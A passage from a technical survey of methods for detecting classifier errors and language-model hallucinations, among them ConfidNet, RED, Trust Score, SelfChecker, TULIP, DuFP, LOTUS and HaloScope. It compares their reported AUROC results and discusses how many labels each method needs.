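| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.530 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.738 |

On the three easier tasks, a detector trained on held-out data did worse than MSP. The MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate, so 6,000 held-out images would contain fewer than 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, the held-out images would contain about 1,700 errors and the much larger training set about 2,000. ConfidNet performed almost equally well when trained on either set. The number of errors seems to matter more than whether the images were new to the base classifier.

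ConfidNet's advantage over MSP is smaller in AUROC, at most about 0.013 on these five tasks. Part of the advantage comes from the fine-tuned copy. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet with frozen features had an AUPR of 0.713, no better than MSP, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.736. With the small convolutional network on MNIST, frozen features produced most of the gain.

ConfidNet computes its target from the training set's class labels, so it needs no additional labelled examples and no labels from a new distribution. On ImageNet, however, a detector with this target accepted every error. Luo and colleagues found that detectors trained on plain error labels also accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They designed a different loss function to separate correct answers from errors, and report that it improved detection on ImageNet.

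### Correcting MSP instead of replacing it

A detector with few errors to learn from could start from MSP and learn only how to correct it. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) does this with a method called RED. Each training example gets a target of 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtracting MSP from the target gives a residual. A right answer with an MSP of 0.9 has a residual of 0.1, and a wrong answer with the same MSP has a residual of −0.9. RED predicts the residual for a new input and adds it to MSP.

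The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, which estimates a value at a new point from the values at similar known points. Let r be the list of known residuals, K the table of similarities between all pairs of known examples, k the similarities between the new example and each known one, and s² the noise level. The predicted residual and its variance are

r̂ = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹r

v = k₀ − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

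where k₀ is the similarity of the new example to itself. Two examples count as similar if their inputs are close, their softmax outputs are close, or both. Far from all known examples, k is near zero, so the correction vanishes and RED falls back on MSP. The variance rises at the same time, which marks the score as uncertain.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 datasets from the UCI repository, most of them tables of measurements rather than images. By average precision, which is close to AUPR, RED was significantly better than MSP on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. By AUROC, it was better on 61 and worse on one. Its relative gain was largest on datasets with few errors, but this compares different datasets rather than varying the number of labels within one. Any gain also looks larger in relative terms when MSP's score is low.

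In the image-classifier experiments, every detector read the logits. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, average precision was 0.499 for RED, 0.471 for MSP and 0.458 for ConfidNet. ConfidNet scored below MSP in this retest, but it was designed to read penultimate-layer features, which it did not have here. RED's gain is evidence that correcting MSP works well, but it is little evidence about hidden layers, because RED did not read them either. The same correction could in principle use hidden features to measure similarity.

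RED's variance formula contains no residuals, so once the similarity measure is fixed, the variance depends on where the known examples lie and not on which answers were wrong. It therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is, and Qiu and Miikkulainen used it to detect out-of-distribution inputs. When they gave a CIFAR-10 classifier SVHN images, the variance reached an average precision of 0.863, compared with 0.830 for MSP.

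RED computes its error labels from the class labels of the base classifier's training and validation sets, so it needs no labels from the new distribution. If the classifier makes no errors on either set, RED cannot learn, and Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest reserving some data that contain at least one error.

### Detectors since 2025

Researchers still use the two-model design. In *Probing Network Decisions*, Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), of KAIST and the company INEEJI, trained a small network on a classifier's penultimate-layer features to predict whether its answer was a "hit" or a "miss". They labeled the hits and misses by comparing the classifier's answers with an annotated dataset, although the paper's subtitle includes the words "without Label Information". The small network therefore uses error labels, but none from a new distribution.

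Once the prober has been trained with labels, Joung and colleagues use it to alter images without needing their class labels. They take an image that the prober scores as a miss and change it with an image-generating model until the hit score rises. On MNIST, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 25% to 90%, although these percentages could come from as few as 20 images.

The prober's AUROC was 0.984 on MNIST, 0.864 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and 0.842 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. Joung and colleagues give no MSP baseline, so these results don't show whether the hidden features added anything beyond MSP. Their analysis suggests that the prober mostly recovers the classifier's confidence. On all four datasets, answers it scored as hits had significantly higher MSP than those it scored as misses.

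*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Its detector takes as input the representations of the image and the chosen description, along with a weighted mixture of the representations of all the descriptions. It learns from labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. Each error has a weight of log(1 + R/W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers in a training batch, so at 90% accuracy an error counts about 2.3 times as much as a right answer.

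Lafon and colleagues found that training a detector on plain error labels worked better than training it to predict the model's loss, the reverse of the ConfidNet result. A likely reason is that they had more errors to train on. Their vision-language model classifies images without training on the dataset's class labels, so the whole labelled training set can serve as held-out data. The method still needs many class labels to identify the errors. *FailSAE* (2026) also trains a detector on a vision-language model's known failures, and separates ordinary errors from those caused by unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated images.

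Comparison with a detector that reads only the input image would show whether hidden features make errors easier to learn. In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) trained such a detector on held-out error labels for a deliberately weak CIFAR-10 classifier with 64.08% accuracy. However, some of their figures are impossible, so the results can't show whether hidden features help. With 80% of answers accepted, even a perfect ranking could reach an accuracy of only 64.08/0.8 = 80.1%, but they report 81.1% for their detector combined with maximum softmax probability (MSP).

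Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trains a detector on activations from five points in a frozen ResNet-50. To get more error labels, Arunan rotates, shifts and distorts labelled CIFAR-10 images. The class label stays valid after each change, so one labelled image can yield several error labels. Three training runs gave AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so the second run did no better than chance. MSP scored only 0.505 in the same experiment, although the classifier was 94% accurate and Chen and colleagues had measured 0.91 for MSP with a ResNet on the same dataset. A baseline this close to chance suggests a fault in the evaluation, which makes the detector's apparent advantage hard to trust.

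## Experiments with detectors that need no examples of errors

When examples of errors are scarce, a detector can also model the hidden-layer features of ordinary inputs and flag answers that do not fit. These detectors usually still need class labels, and some use known errors to tune their settings.

### Distance to a class mean

The simplest version stores the average features of each class and measures how far a new input lies from the average of its predicted class. Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, although features vary more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If μ is the class mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the squared distance of features φ is

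D²(φ) = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

Suppose a network has two features, and the dog class has mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation between the features. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common for a dog, while the second is four standard deviations away, which is very unusual.

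Jimenez and Katzfuss use a closely related score, the density of the features under one bell curve (a Gaussian) per class. They estimate each mean and covariance from the training images with that class label, and add up the densities for all K classes:

p(φ) = p(class 1) p(φ | class 1) + … + p(class K) p(φ | class K)

Within one class, the density falls as the Mahalanobis distance rises. But the total density across classes does not depend on which class the classifier predicted. If the classifier labels a cat "dog" but the cat's features lie among those of other cats, the total density is high and the detector misses the error. The distance to the dog mean would be large and could reveal the error. Total density therefore suits out-of-distribution (OOD) detection better than error prediction.

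Both scores need enough class labels to estimate a covariance matrix. With 100 labelled images in a class, the matrix for 768 features has a rank of at most 99, so it has no inverse and the formula can't be computed. Pooling all classes into one covariance matrix helps, as does reducing the number of features first.

### Distance to individual examples

A mean describes a class poorly if the class forms several clusters, such as front and side views of cars. Nearest-neighbour detectors instead compare the new input with individual training examples. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, tested three nearest-neighbour scores on ImageNet. They stored the penultimate features of all 1.2 million training images, which took 5 GB of memory, and found the 200 closest to each new image. The first score was the average distance to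 these neighbours. The second was the average distance to only those labelled with the predicted class. The third was the number of neighbours with that label, regardless of distance.

Trust Score compares two distances. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define it as

Trust Score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

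Each distance is measured to the closest stored example of the class. A score of 3 means that the closest other class is three times as far away as the predicted one, and a score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one. A single stray example could make a class seem nearer than it is, so Jiang and colleagues first discard a fraction of each class's examples, taken from its sparsest regions. They skipped this step on larger datasets and still got reasonable results.

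In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Trust Score identified a classifier's correct answers better than the classifier's own confidence did when the examples had a small or moderate number of features, but it had more difficulty with high-dimensional features. Distances in a network's later layers generally worked better than distances in earlier ones. The method needs class labels for the stored examples, and Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose what fraction of those examples to discard.

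They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the classes, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. As they point out, this does not guarantee that the score can predict errors, because even the best possible classifier can be wrong. If a blurred picture shows a dog with probability 0.6 and a cat with probability 0.4, the best possible answer is "dog", which is wrong 40% of the time. Trust Score can expose answers that differ from the best possible one, but it cannot expose errors like this.

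### Wrong answers in the middle of a class

All of these scores miss a cat whose features lie in the middle of the dog cluster. If the network maps the cat to (0, 0), the mean of the dog class above, and answers "dog", the squared Mahalanobis distance is 0, the best possible score. A correctly labeled dog at (0, 2) scores 16. No threshold on this distance can therefore reject the wrong answer without also rejecting the right one.

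The other scores do no better. The dogs in the training set are densest around their mean, so the cat's nearest neighbours are close and nearly all are dogs. If the closest training dog is 0.1 away and the closest training cat is 5 away, the Trust Score is 50. More labelled examples would only increase the detector's confidence, because they would fill in the dog cluster around the misplaced cat.

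Ramalho and Miranda's results suggest that such errors are common. They measured how well each score separated right from wrong answers on ordinary ImageNet validation images.

| Score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|
| MSP | 0.844 |
| Average distance to neighbours | 0.772 |
| Average distance to neighbours in the predicted class | 0.773 |
| Number of neighbours in the predicted class | 0.818 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.786 |

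Every distance measure did worse than maximum softmax probability (MSP). Ramalho and Miranda suggest that the misclassified images still lie close to the training data, and that the network misclassifies them because it fails to distinguish the classes. This would also explain why counting the neighbours' labels worked better than measuring distances, since mixed labels indicate confusion between classes. When the errors came from images of classes missing from the training set, Mahalanobis distance beat MSP, by 0.835 to 0.818.

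These scores used the training images' class labels but no error labels. Ramalho and Miranda also trained a small network on the classifier's known errors, giving it the neighbours' features, whether their labels matched the prediction, and MSP. This network scored 0.862 on the ordinary images, so the neighbours contained information that MSP lacked, but extracting it took both error labels and MSP.

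### Combining the ratio with density

A ratio of distances can miss inputs that are far from all training data. An input 1 away from its predicted class and 3 away from the next nearest class has the same ratio as one that is 10 and 30 away. A density can miss inputs close to the boundary between two classes, because an input that is 1 and 1.1 away still lies in a dense region. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the two measures in a method called DuFP, which chooses the unlabelled test inputs that people should label first to find errors early.

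DuFP works on the penultimate features. For each class c, it finds the distance r(c) from the new input to the k-th nearest training example of that class, with k proportional to the size of the class. In a d-dimensional feature space, the density of the class at that point is proportional to 1/r(c)ᵈ. If c₁ is the predicted class and c₂ is its strongest competitor, and n(c) is the number of training examples in class c, the ambiguity score on a log scale is

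log ambiguity = d log[r(c₁)/r(c₂)] + log[n(c₂)/n(c₁)]

When classes are equal in size, the ambiguity part of DuFP ranks answers by the same kind of ratio as Trust Score. The other part measures low density as the reciprocal of the density in the predicted class, also on a log scale. DuFP rescales both parts to between 0 and 1 over the whole test set and takes a weighted average, normally weighting ambiguity at 0.8 and low density at 0.2.

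Li and colleagues tested error prediction and report APFD, a measure that is higher when errors come earlier in the ranking. For a classifier with error rate e, and leaving ties aside, it is related to AUROC by

APFD = 1 − e/2 − (1 − AUROC)(1 − e)

Converting their results for unaltered test data gives the following AUROCs.

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | MSP | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.5% | 0.864 | 0.905 |
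| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 0.838 | 0.859 |
| SVHN | 95.4% | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 88.8% | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| AGNews (news articles) | 93.5% | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.0% | 0.911 | 0.960 |

DuFP beat MSP on all six datasets, by 0.006 to 0.050. ConfidNet, which learns from the probability of the true class, gained at most about 0.013 over MSP in its own tests. A detector without examples of errors is therefore not necessarily weaker than a trained one. However, the two sets of tests used different networks, and rounding error may have weakened MSP on DBPedia, where DuFP's gain was largest.

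Most of DuFP's signal comes from the ratio. The best weight on low density was small (only 0.01 on ImageNet-100), which fits Ramalho and Miranda's finding that distance alone predicts errors poorly on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour density with a single bell curve per class, the model behind Mahalanobis distance, the results were worse in every setting.

DuFP uses the class label of every training example. Li and colleagues chose its one weight on a labelled tenth of the training data, for which they had to know which answers were wrong. CANARY also tunes one weight on labelled data. Fitting one weight takes far fewer examples of errors than fitting a probe with hundreds of parameters. Li and colleagues recommend reusing their value on similar datasets, which would require no error labels.

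### Density at different depths

The misplaced cat might still be recognizable in an earlier layer. Postels, Blum and colleagues compared feature densities from layers at different depths in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (2020). They ran the training images through a trained network, grouped them by predicted class, and fitted a mixture of five Gaussians to each group. They measured a new input's uncertainty as −log p(φ), where φ is the input's features at that layer and p is the fitted density. Because the groups come from the network's own predictions, this step needs the training images but not their class labels.

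They then altered test images step by step, rotating handwritten digits by up to 180 degrees and adding more and more noise to images of house numbers. Shallow layers soon detected the altered images as new. Deep layers reacted later and behaved more like a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty. Every network in an ensemble has to be trained and run, whereas the density requires one network and one pass.

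The later reaction helps predict errors if the network still answers correctly despite a little noise. Postels and colleagues argue that uncertainty should rise only where the network's performance falls, so spotting new data well is not enough.

They also tested OOD detection with a ResNet-18. Here AUROC is the chance that a new image gets a higher surprise score than a familiar one.

| Trained on | New images | Layer 1 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble of 10 |
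|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | SVHN turned by 90° | 0.615 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |

Shallow layers can be excellent or useless for detecting unfamiliar images, depending on how those images differ from the training images. The first layer of a convolutional network responds to small local patterns such as edges, which probably change little when the whole picture is rotated. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, scores from the first layer ranked the house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10's own test images in 96% of comparisons. Layer 34 did not have this problem, but it has only ten values, one for each class, so its results are evidence about the network's output more than about its hidden layers.

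Another experiment shows how much OOD detection can differ from error prediction. Postels and colleagues trained networks to also reconstruct the input from a hidden layer, which forces that layer to keep more detail. As they gave this extra task more weight, the layer's density detected altered images with a higher AUROC, but the networks' accuracy on those images still fell in the same way.

Postels and colleagues came closest to predicting errors when they used Bayes' rule to turn the densities into class probabilities, measured the spread of those probabilities, and plotted accuracy against it. Deep layers gave curves similar to those from the softmax output, so the experiment shows no clear gain over the output. Some shallow layers did poorly, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating densities in so many dimensions.

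### Agreement between layers

Densities at several layers can also supply several opinions on the class. SelfChecker, a system by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), described in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, raises an alarm when these conflict with the network's answer. It works as follows:

1. For every layer and class, place a small bell curve on the features of each training example of that class, and average the curves to get a density.
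2. For a new input, find the class with the highest density at each layer. This is the layer's inferred class.
3. Compute the share of selected layers that agree with the final answer, δ = (agreeing layers) / (selected layers).
4. Raise an alarm if δ is below 1/2.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a 6 that a small network classifies as a 1. The classes inferred from the network's three convolutional layers are 1, 6 and 6. Only one of these matches the network's output, so δ is 1/3 and SelfChecker raises an alarm. For a picture of a 3 that the network classifies correctly, the inferred classes are 3, 3 and 2, so δ is 2/3 and there is no alarm.

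The SelfChecker experiments tested error prediction on four image datasets, using ordinary test images and three kinds of network. On average, SelfChecker caught 60.56% of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 2.04% of right ones. ConfidNet caught 54.30%, with false alarms on about 4%. DISSECTOR, which trains extra classifiers on the hidden layers, caught 60.13%, with false alarms on almost 8%.

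Results varied widely around the averages. With VGG-16, SelfChecker caught 84% of the errors on CIFAR-100 but 47% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 network misclassified about 783 of 10,000 images. SelfChecker caught about 386 of these errors and raised about 107 false alarms, so roughly four in five of its alarms were correct.

SelfChecker still needs labelled errors, because it uses them to choose which layers vote. For each predicted class, it tries every combination of layers on 10,000 labelled validation images and keeps the one that best separates the network's errors from its correct answers. A network with 16 layers has 65,535 combinations. A second check, which Xiao and colleagues call boosting, uses the validation labels to choose more layers that suggest an alternative answer. If this matches the network's answer, SelfChecker cancels the alarm.

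Tests with VGG-16 on Fashion-MNIST show how much the labelled errors contribute. The network made 625 errors on 10,000 test images.

| Version of SelfChecker | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All layers vote | 209 | 230 |
| Selected layers vote | 317 | 329 |
| Selected layers vote, with the second check | about 293 | about 81 |

Only the version of SelfChecker in which all layers vote needs no error labels, and more than half of its alarms were false. Much of SelfChecker's advantage therefore comes from learning from known errors. This reliance also makes the comparison with ConfidNet uneven, because Xiao and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the base classifier's training set, where the classifier makes few errors, and used the validation images only to set ConfidNet's threshold.

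The researchers did not include maximum softmax probability (MSP) in their comparison. They dismissed it because 75% of VGG-16's errors on CIFAR-10 had an MSP above 0.7, but a higher threshold might still have separated these errors from the correct answers.

SelfChecker was better at detecting errors than at correcting them. When it replaced the network's answer with its own suggestion after each alarm, accuracy rose by an average of about 0.14 percentage points on the ten-class datasets and fell by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of classes and to having only 100 validation images per class instead of 1,000.

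### Uncertainty from layers before features collapse

Feature collapse can remove the differences between inputs before the last layer, so TULIP takes its uncertainty estimates from several points along the network. Benkert and colleagues attach a small classifier after every third block of a ResNet and train all of them together with the main network. Each one ends in an approximate Gaussian process, which is meant to make its scores less certain far from the training data. If its scores for the K classes are g₁ to g_K, its uncertainty is

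u = K / (K + e^g₁ + … + e^g_K)

With ten classes and every score at 0, u is 10/20, or 0.5. Raising one score to 5 lowers u to about 0.06. TULIP's final estimate is a weighted average of values of u. The main network still supplies the answer.

Benkert and colleagues fit the weights without error labels. They take unlabelled images from the training distribution, count how often the answer changes from one internal classifier to the next, and treat images with many changes as uncertain. They then use logistic regression to find the weights with which the individual uncertainties best predict whether an image has many changes. Fitting the weights raised a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.840, with equal weights, to 0.946.

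The paper bases its claim that TULIP needs less labelled data on this procedure. It removed the class labels from 10% of the training images, fitted the weights on those images, and trained the network on the other 90% with their labels. On CIFAR-10 this saves 5,000 of the 50,000 class labels, all of which the competing methods used. The saving is real, but it doesn't show that TULIP works when labels are scarce.

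Most of the tests concern out-of-distribution detection. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, TULIP detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.859 for a standard network's softmax score and 0.857 for an ensemble of five networks. TULIP's advantage was smaller when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.946 for TULIP, 0.927 for the softmax score and 0.943 for the ensemble. SNGP, which constrains training so that the network preserves distances between inputs up to its last layer, scored higher than all three on CIFAR-10, at 0.976.

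Benkert and colleagues tested error prediction on CT scans of eleven organs. They trained each network on scans from one viewing plane, such as slices from front to back, and tested it on a mixture of scans from that plane and another. TULIP's AUROC was 0.007 to 0.024 higher than a standard network's across the six combinations of planes. Part of this gain may come from recognizing the unfamiliar plane. If a network makes more errors on the new plane, a detector that merely gives lower confidence to every scan from that plane will score well, even if it can't tell right from wrong answers within either plane.

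TULIP also trains its internal classifiers together with the main network, which changes the main network, so the methods were not predicting the same set of errors. On ImageNet, Benkert and colleagues left a trained ResNet-101 unchanged and added the internal classifiers afterwards. TULIP then separated corrupted images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.885, against 0.867 for the standard network. This experiment again tested OOD detection, but it shows that the method can work on a frozen network.

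Probabilistic skip connections also start from a trained network, but usually use only one layer. For every layer, Jimenez and Katzfuss compute their collapse measure, which has a cutoff of 0.2, and the accuracy of a simple classifier that assigns each validation image to the class with the nearest mean. They choose the most accurate layer among those whose collapse measure is above the cutoff, and combine the layers on either side of the cutoff if the choice is close.

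In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the chosen layer had a collapse measure of 0.28 and a nearest-mean accuracy of 95%. Earlier layers can be large, and this one has 131,072 features, so a full covariance matrix would have about 17 billion entries. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore compress the features before fitting one bell curve per class to detect unfamiliar inputs and a new linear classifier to give class probabilities. The method needs no error labels, but it uses class labels from the training set to fit both models and from the validation set to choose the layer.

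The experiments tested out-of-distribution detection and calibration but not error prediction. For a VGG-16 trained on handwritten digits, detecting pictures of clothing gave an AUROC of 0.93 with the last hidden layer and 1.00 with the chosen earlier layer. For a ResNet-18, both layers gave 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the new linear classifier reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.023 to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%.

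Some of the training digits were deliberately ambiguous and could pass for more than one number. Telling these apart from clear digits is closer to error prediction, because a classifier is likely to be wrong on ambiguous inputs. The earlier layer did worse on this task. The spread of the class probabilities separated ambiguous from clear digits with an AUROC of 0.97 in the original ResNet-18 and 0.93 with the skip connection, compared with 0.98 and 0.95 in VGG-16.

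## Experiments that vary the number of labels

Researchers tested most of the detectors above at a single label count, including TULIP, which saved a tenth of the class labels. A researcher can measure how quickly detection worsens with fewer labels by fitting the same detector on smaller and smaller labelled sets and scoring each version on the same test data. Another approach replaces error labels with substitutes that are easier to get, such as guesses about unlabelled answers or another model's judgments.

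### Fitting the same detector with fewer labels

Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, made an early test of this kind. Their detector attaches small stacks of fully connected layers to several hidden layers of a frozen image classifier. Each stack reduces the features at its layer to one number per class, and a final linear layer combines the stacks' outputs into scores g₁ to g_K for the K classes. The exponentials of these scores, α_c = e^(g_c), define a Dirichlet distribution over the possible class probabilities. Its average probability for class c is

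p(c) = α_c / α₀, where α₀ = α₁ + … + α_K

The sum of the α values, α₀, is called the precision. With three classes, α = (8, 1, 1) and α = (80, 10, 10) both give average probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the precision is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. The higher precision means that the distribution is much more concentrated around those averages. A low top probability suggests that the classes are hard to tell apart, while a low precision suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

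Shen and colleagues train the detector on the class labels of the original training set. For an image of class y, training maximizes

ψ(α_y) − ψ(α₀) − λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Here ψ is the digamma function, and the first two terms equal the expected log-probability of the true class. The last term discourages overconfidence by penalizing the distance from a Dirichlet distribution that treats all sets of class probabilities as equally plausible. This formula uses no error labels, but for error prediction, Shen and colleagues stop training when the detector best separates right from wrong answers on a held-out fifth of the training images, so known errors still affect the result.

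In one experiment, they fitted the detector on a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, which gave it about 5,000 class labels. They tested it on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, not error prediction. The table gives the average AUROC and spread over five runs for two sets of unfamiliar images, SVHN house numbers and LSUN classroom photographs.

| Score | SVHN, all labels | SVHN, 10% | LSUN, all labels | LSUN, 10% |
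|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.956 ± 0.036 | 0.909 ± 0.055 | 0.891 ± 0.024 | 0.869 ± 0.070 |
| Entropy of the average probabilities | 0.963 ± 0.030 | 0.900 ± 0.071 | 0.896 ± 0.034 | 0.887 ± 0.064 |
| Precision | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 0.951 ± 0.005 | 0.954 ± 0.017 |

Precision performed almost as well with 10% of the labels, which supports the paper's claim that the detector needs little data for OOD detection. The other two scores, which Shen and colleagues use for error prediction, performed worse with fewer labels and varied much more between runs. On LSUN, the top probability scored below the base classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP), which scored 0.887. The base classifier had trained on the full labelled set, so only the detector needed fewer labels.

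Shen and colleagues tested error prediction only with all the labels. The detector's top probability had an AUROC of 0.974 on MNIST (against 0.967 for MSP), 0.922 on CIFAR-10 (0.921) and 0.858 on CIFAR-100 (0.868). Its AUPR on CIFAR-10 was clearly higher than MSP's, at 0.542 against 0.466. But the new layers also make their own class predictions, and they scored the detector on errors in those instead of the base classifier's errors. Since AUPR tends to rise with the error rate, some of the gain may come from extra errors by the new layers. In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues' detector, which uses probes at every layer, scored below MSP on all three datasets.

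Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, varied the number of labels for error prediction itself. Like most of the literature on language models, they call a false answer a hallucination. Their method, LOTUS, compresses a language model's hidden states without labels and uses error labels only for a small classifier at the end. It works as follows:

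1. At each of nine consecutive layers, summarize every feature over the tokens of the answer by its maximum and by its 5th and 95th percentiles. Compute the same percentiles for the change from one layer to the next.
2. Compress each kind of summary, using directions fitted to unlabelled answers.
3. Fit a random forest, a collection of 200 decision trees, to the compressed features and the error labels.

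For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the maxima form a table X with nine rows, one per layer, and 3,584 columns, one per feature. LOTUS reduces it to

G = U_Lᵀ X U_F

where U_L keeps five combinations of layers and U_F keeps 64 combinations of features. G therefore has 320 numbers instead of 32,256. With the other two summaries, each answer has 896 numbers in all. LOTUS chooses U_L and U_F to preserve as much variation between answers as possible. Random combinations of the same total size gave AUROCs 0.024 to 0.052 lower, so here the main directions of variation do contain useful information about errors.

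Sharma and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and labelled them automatically by comparing them with reference answers. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and each TyDiQA-GP question comes with a passage containing the answer. The table shows the AUROC when LOTUS had 5% to 100% of the labelled training questions. The last column gives the best AUROC among six methods that Sharma and colleagues class as label-free.

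| Language model and dataset | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% | Best label-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.741 | 0.840 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.729 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.875 | 0.892 | 0.694 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.685 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.628 |

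Halving the labels lowered the AUROC by only 0.015 to 0.026, while cutting them to 5% lowered it by 0.08 to 0.14. Even with 5% of the labels, LOTUS beat every label-free method in all four cases, though only narrowly for Qwen2.5-7B on TyDiQA-GP. Results with the smallest label sets were erratic. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, doubling the labels from 5% to 10% lowered the AUROC, probably because the result depends heavily on which questions are in the sample.

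These percentages correspond to few questions but many answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and at most three quarters of them are available for training, so 5% is at most about 30 questions with 300 labelled answers. For TyDiQA-GP, it is at most about 17 questions with 165 answers. Ten answers to one question are less useful than answers to ten different questions, because they share a topic and often a mistake. When Sharma and colleagues split the data by answer instead of by question, most questions had answers in both the training and test sets. LOTUS's AUROC then rose by between 0.024 and 0.119 across their experiments, so splitting the data this way can make a small number of labels look more effective than it is.

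Sharma and colleagues also compared LOTUS with principal component analysis, a standard compression method that uses no labels and treats the whole table as one long list. LOTUS was better by 0.027 on average with 10% of the labels and by 0.003 with all of them, but principal component analysis did better in some cases. The comparison doesn't show how much compression reduces the need for labels, because both methods compress.

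Labels for one language model's answers can also replace labels for another's. The compressed features of two models have different meanings, so Sharma and colleagues had both models read the same unlabelled answers and fitted a linear map from one set of features to the other. With this map, a detector trained on the first model had an AUROC on the second model's answers 0.018 to 0.060 lower than that of a detector trained on the second model's own labels. Without the map, transferred detectors had AUROCs between 0.444 and 0.637. Mapping the features could save labels whenever a new model replaces an old one, at least for questions of the same kind.

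### Guessing labels for unlabelled answers

A language model in use produces large numbers of answers that nobody has checked. HaloScope, which Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, introduced, guesses which of them are false and trains a detector on the guesses. It takes the hidden state at the last token of each answer, subtracts the average over all answers, and finds the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the hidden states vary most. With k directions, the score of an answer with centred hidden state f is

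ζ = (1/k) [σ₁(f · v₁)² + … + σ_k(f · v_k)²]

where σ_j, the singular value, is larger for directions with more variation. HaloScope treats answers with ζ above a threshold as false and the rest as true, then trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart.

The score measures how far an answer lies from the average along the main directions. With one direction and σ₁ = 1, an answer 3 units from the average on either side scores 9, and one 0.5 units away scores 0.25. HaloScope therefore relies on false answers lying farther out than true ones. Du and colleagues justify this by supposing that most answers are true and cluster near the centre, while false ones are abnormal. If the largest variations instead reflect an answer's topic or length, the guessed labels will separate answers by topic or length.

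In Du and colleagues' tests with LLaMA-2-7B on TruthfulQA, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on true labels for the same answers. Perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, had an AUROC of 0.568.

Du and colleagues still used 100 labelled answers to choose HaloScope's layer, number of directions and threshold. They also set aside a quarter of the data for testing, which left about 510 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, with their labels, to train the fully supervised classifier. HaloScope came within 0.024 of that classifier's score with about a fifth as many labels. Du and colleagues did not test a classifier trained directly on the 100 labelled answers, so their results don't show whether HaloScope's guessing improves on using those labels alone.

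HaloScope did less well in later tests with other models. Sharma and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.515 and 0.742 across two models and four datasets. On TyDiQA-GP it scored 0.668 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.515 with LLaMA-3.1-8B, whereas Du and colleagues had reported 0.940 with LLaMA-2-7B. The later results suggest that false answers do not reliably lie farthest from the centre, but they don't contradict the original result, because the two studies used different models and sampled answers differently.

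Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, therefore add a few labels and change the hidden states to separate true from false answers more clearly. Their method learns a single vector v. After the language model has written an answer, the method runs the question and answer through the model again and adds v to the hidden state h of every token at one intermediate layer:

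h → h + λv

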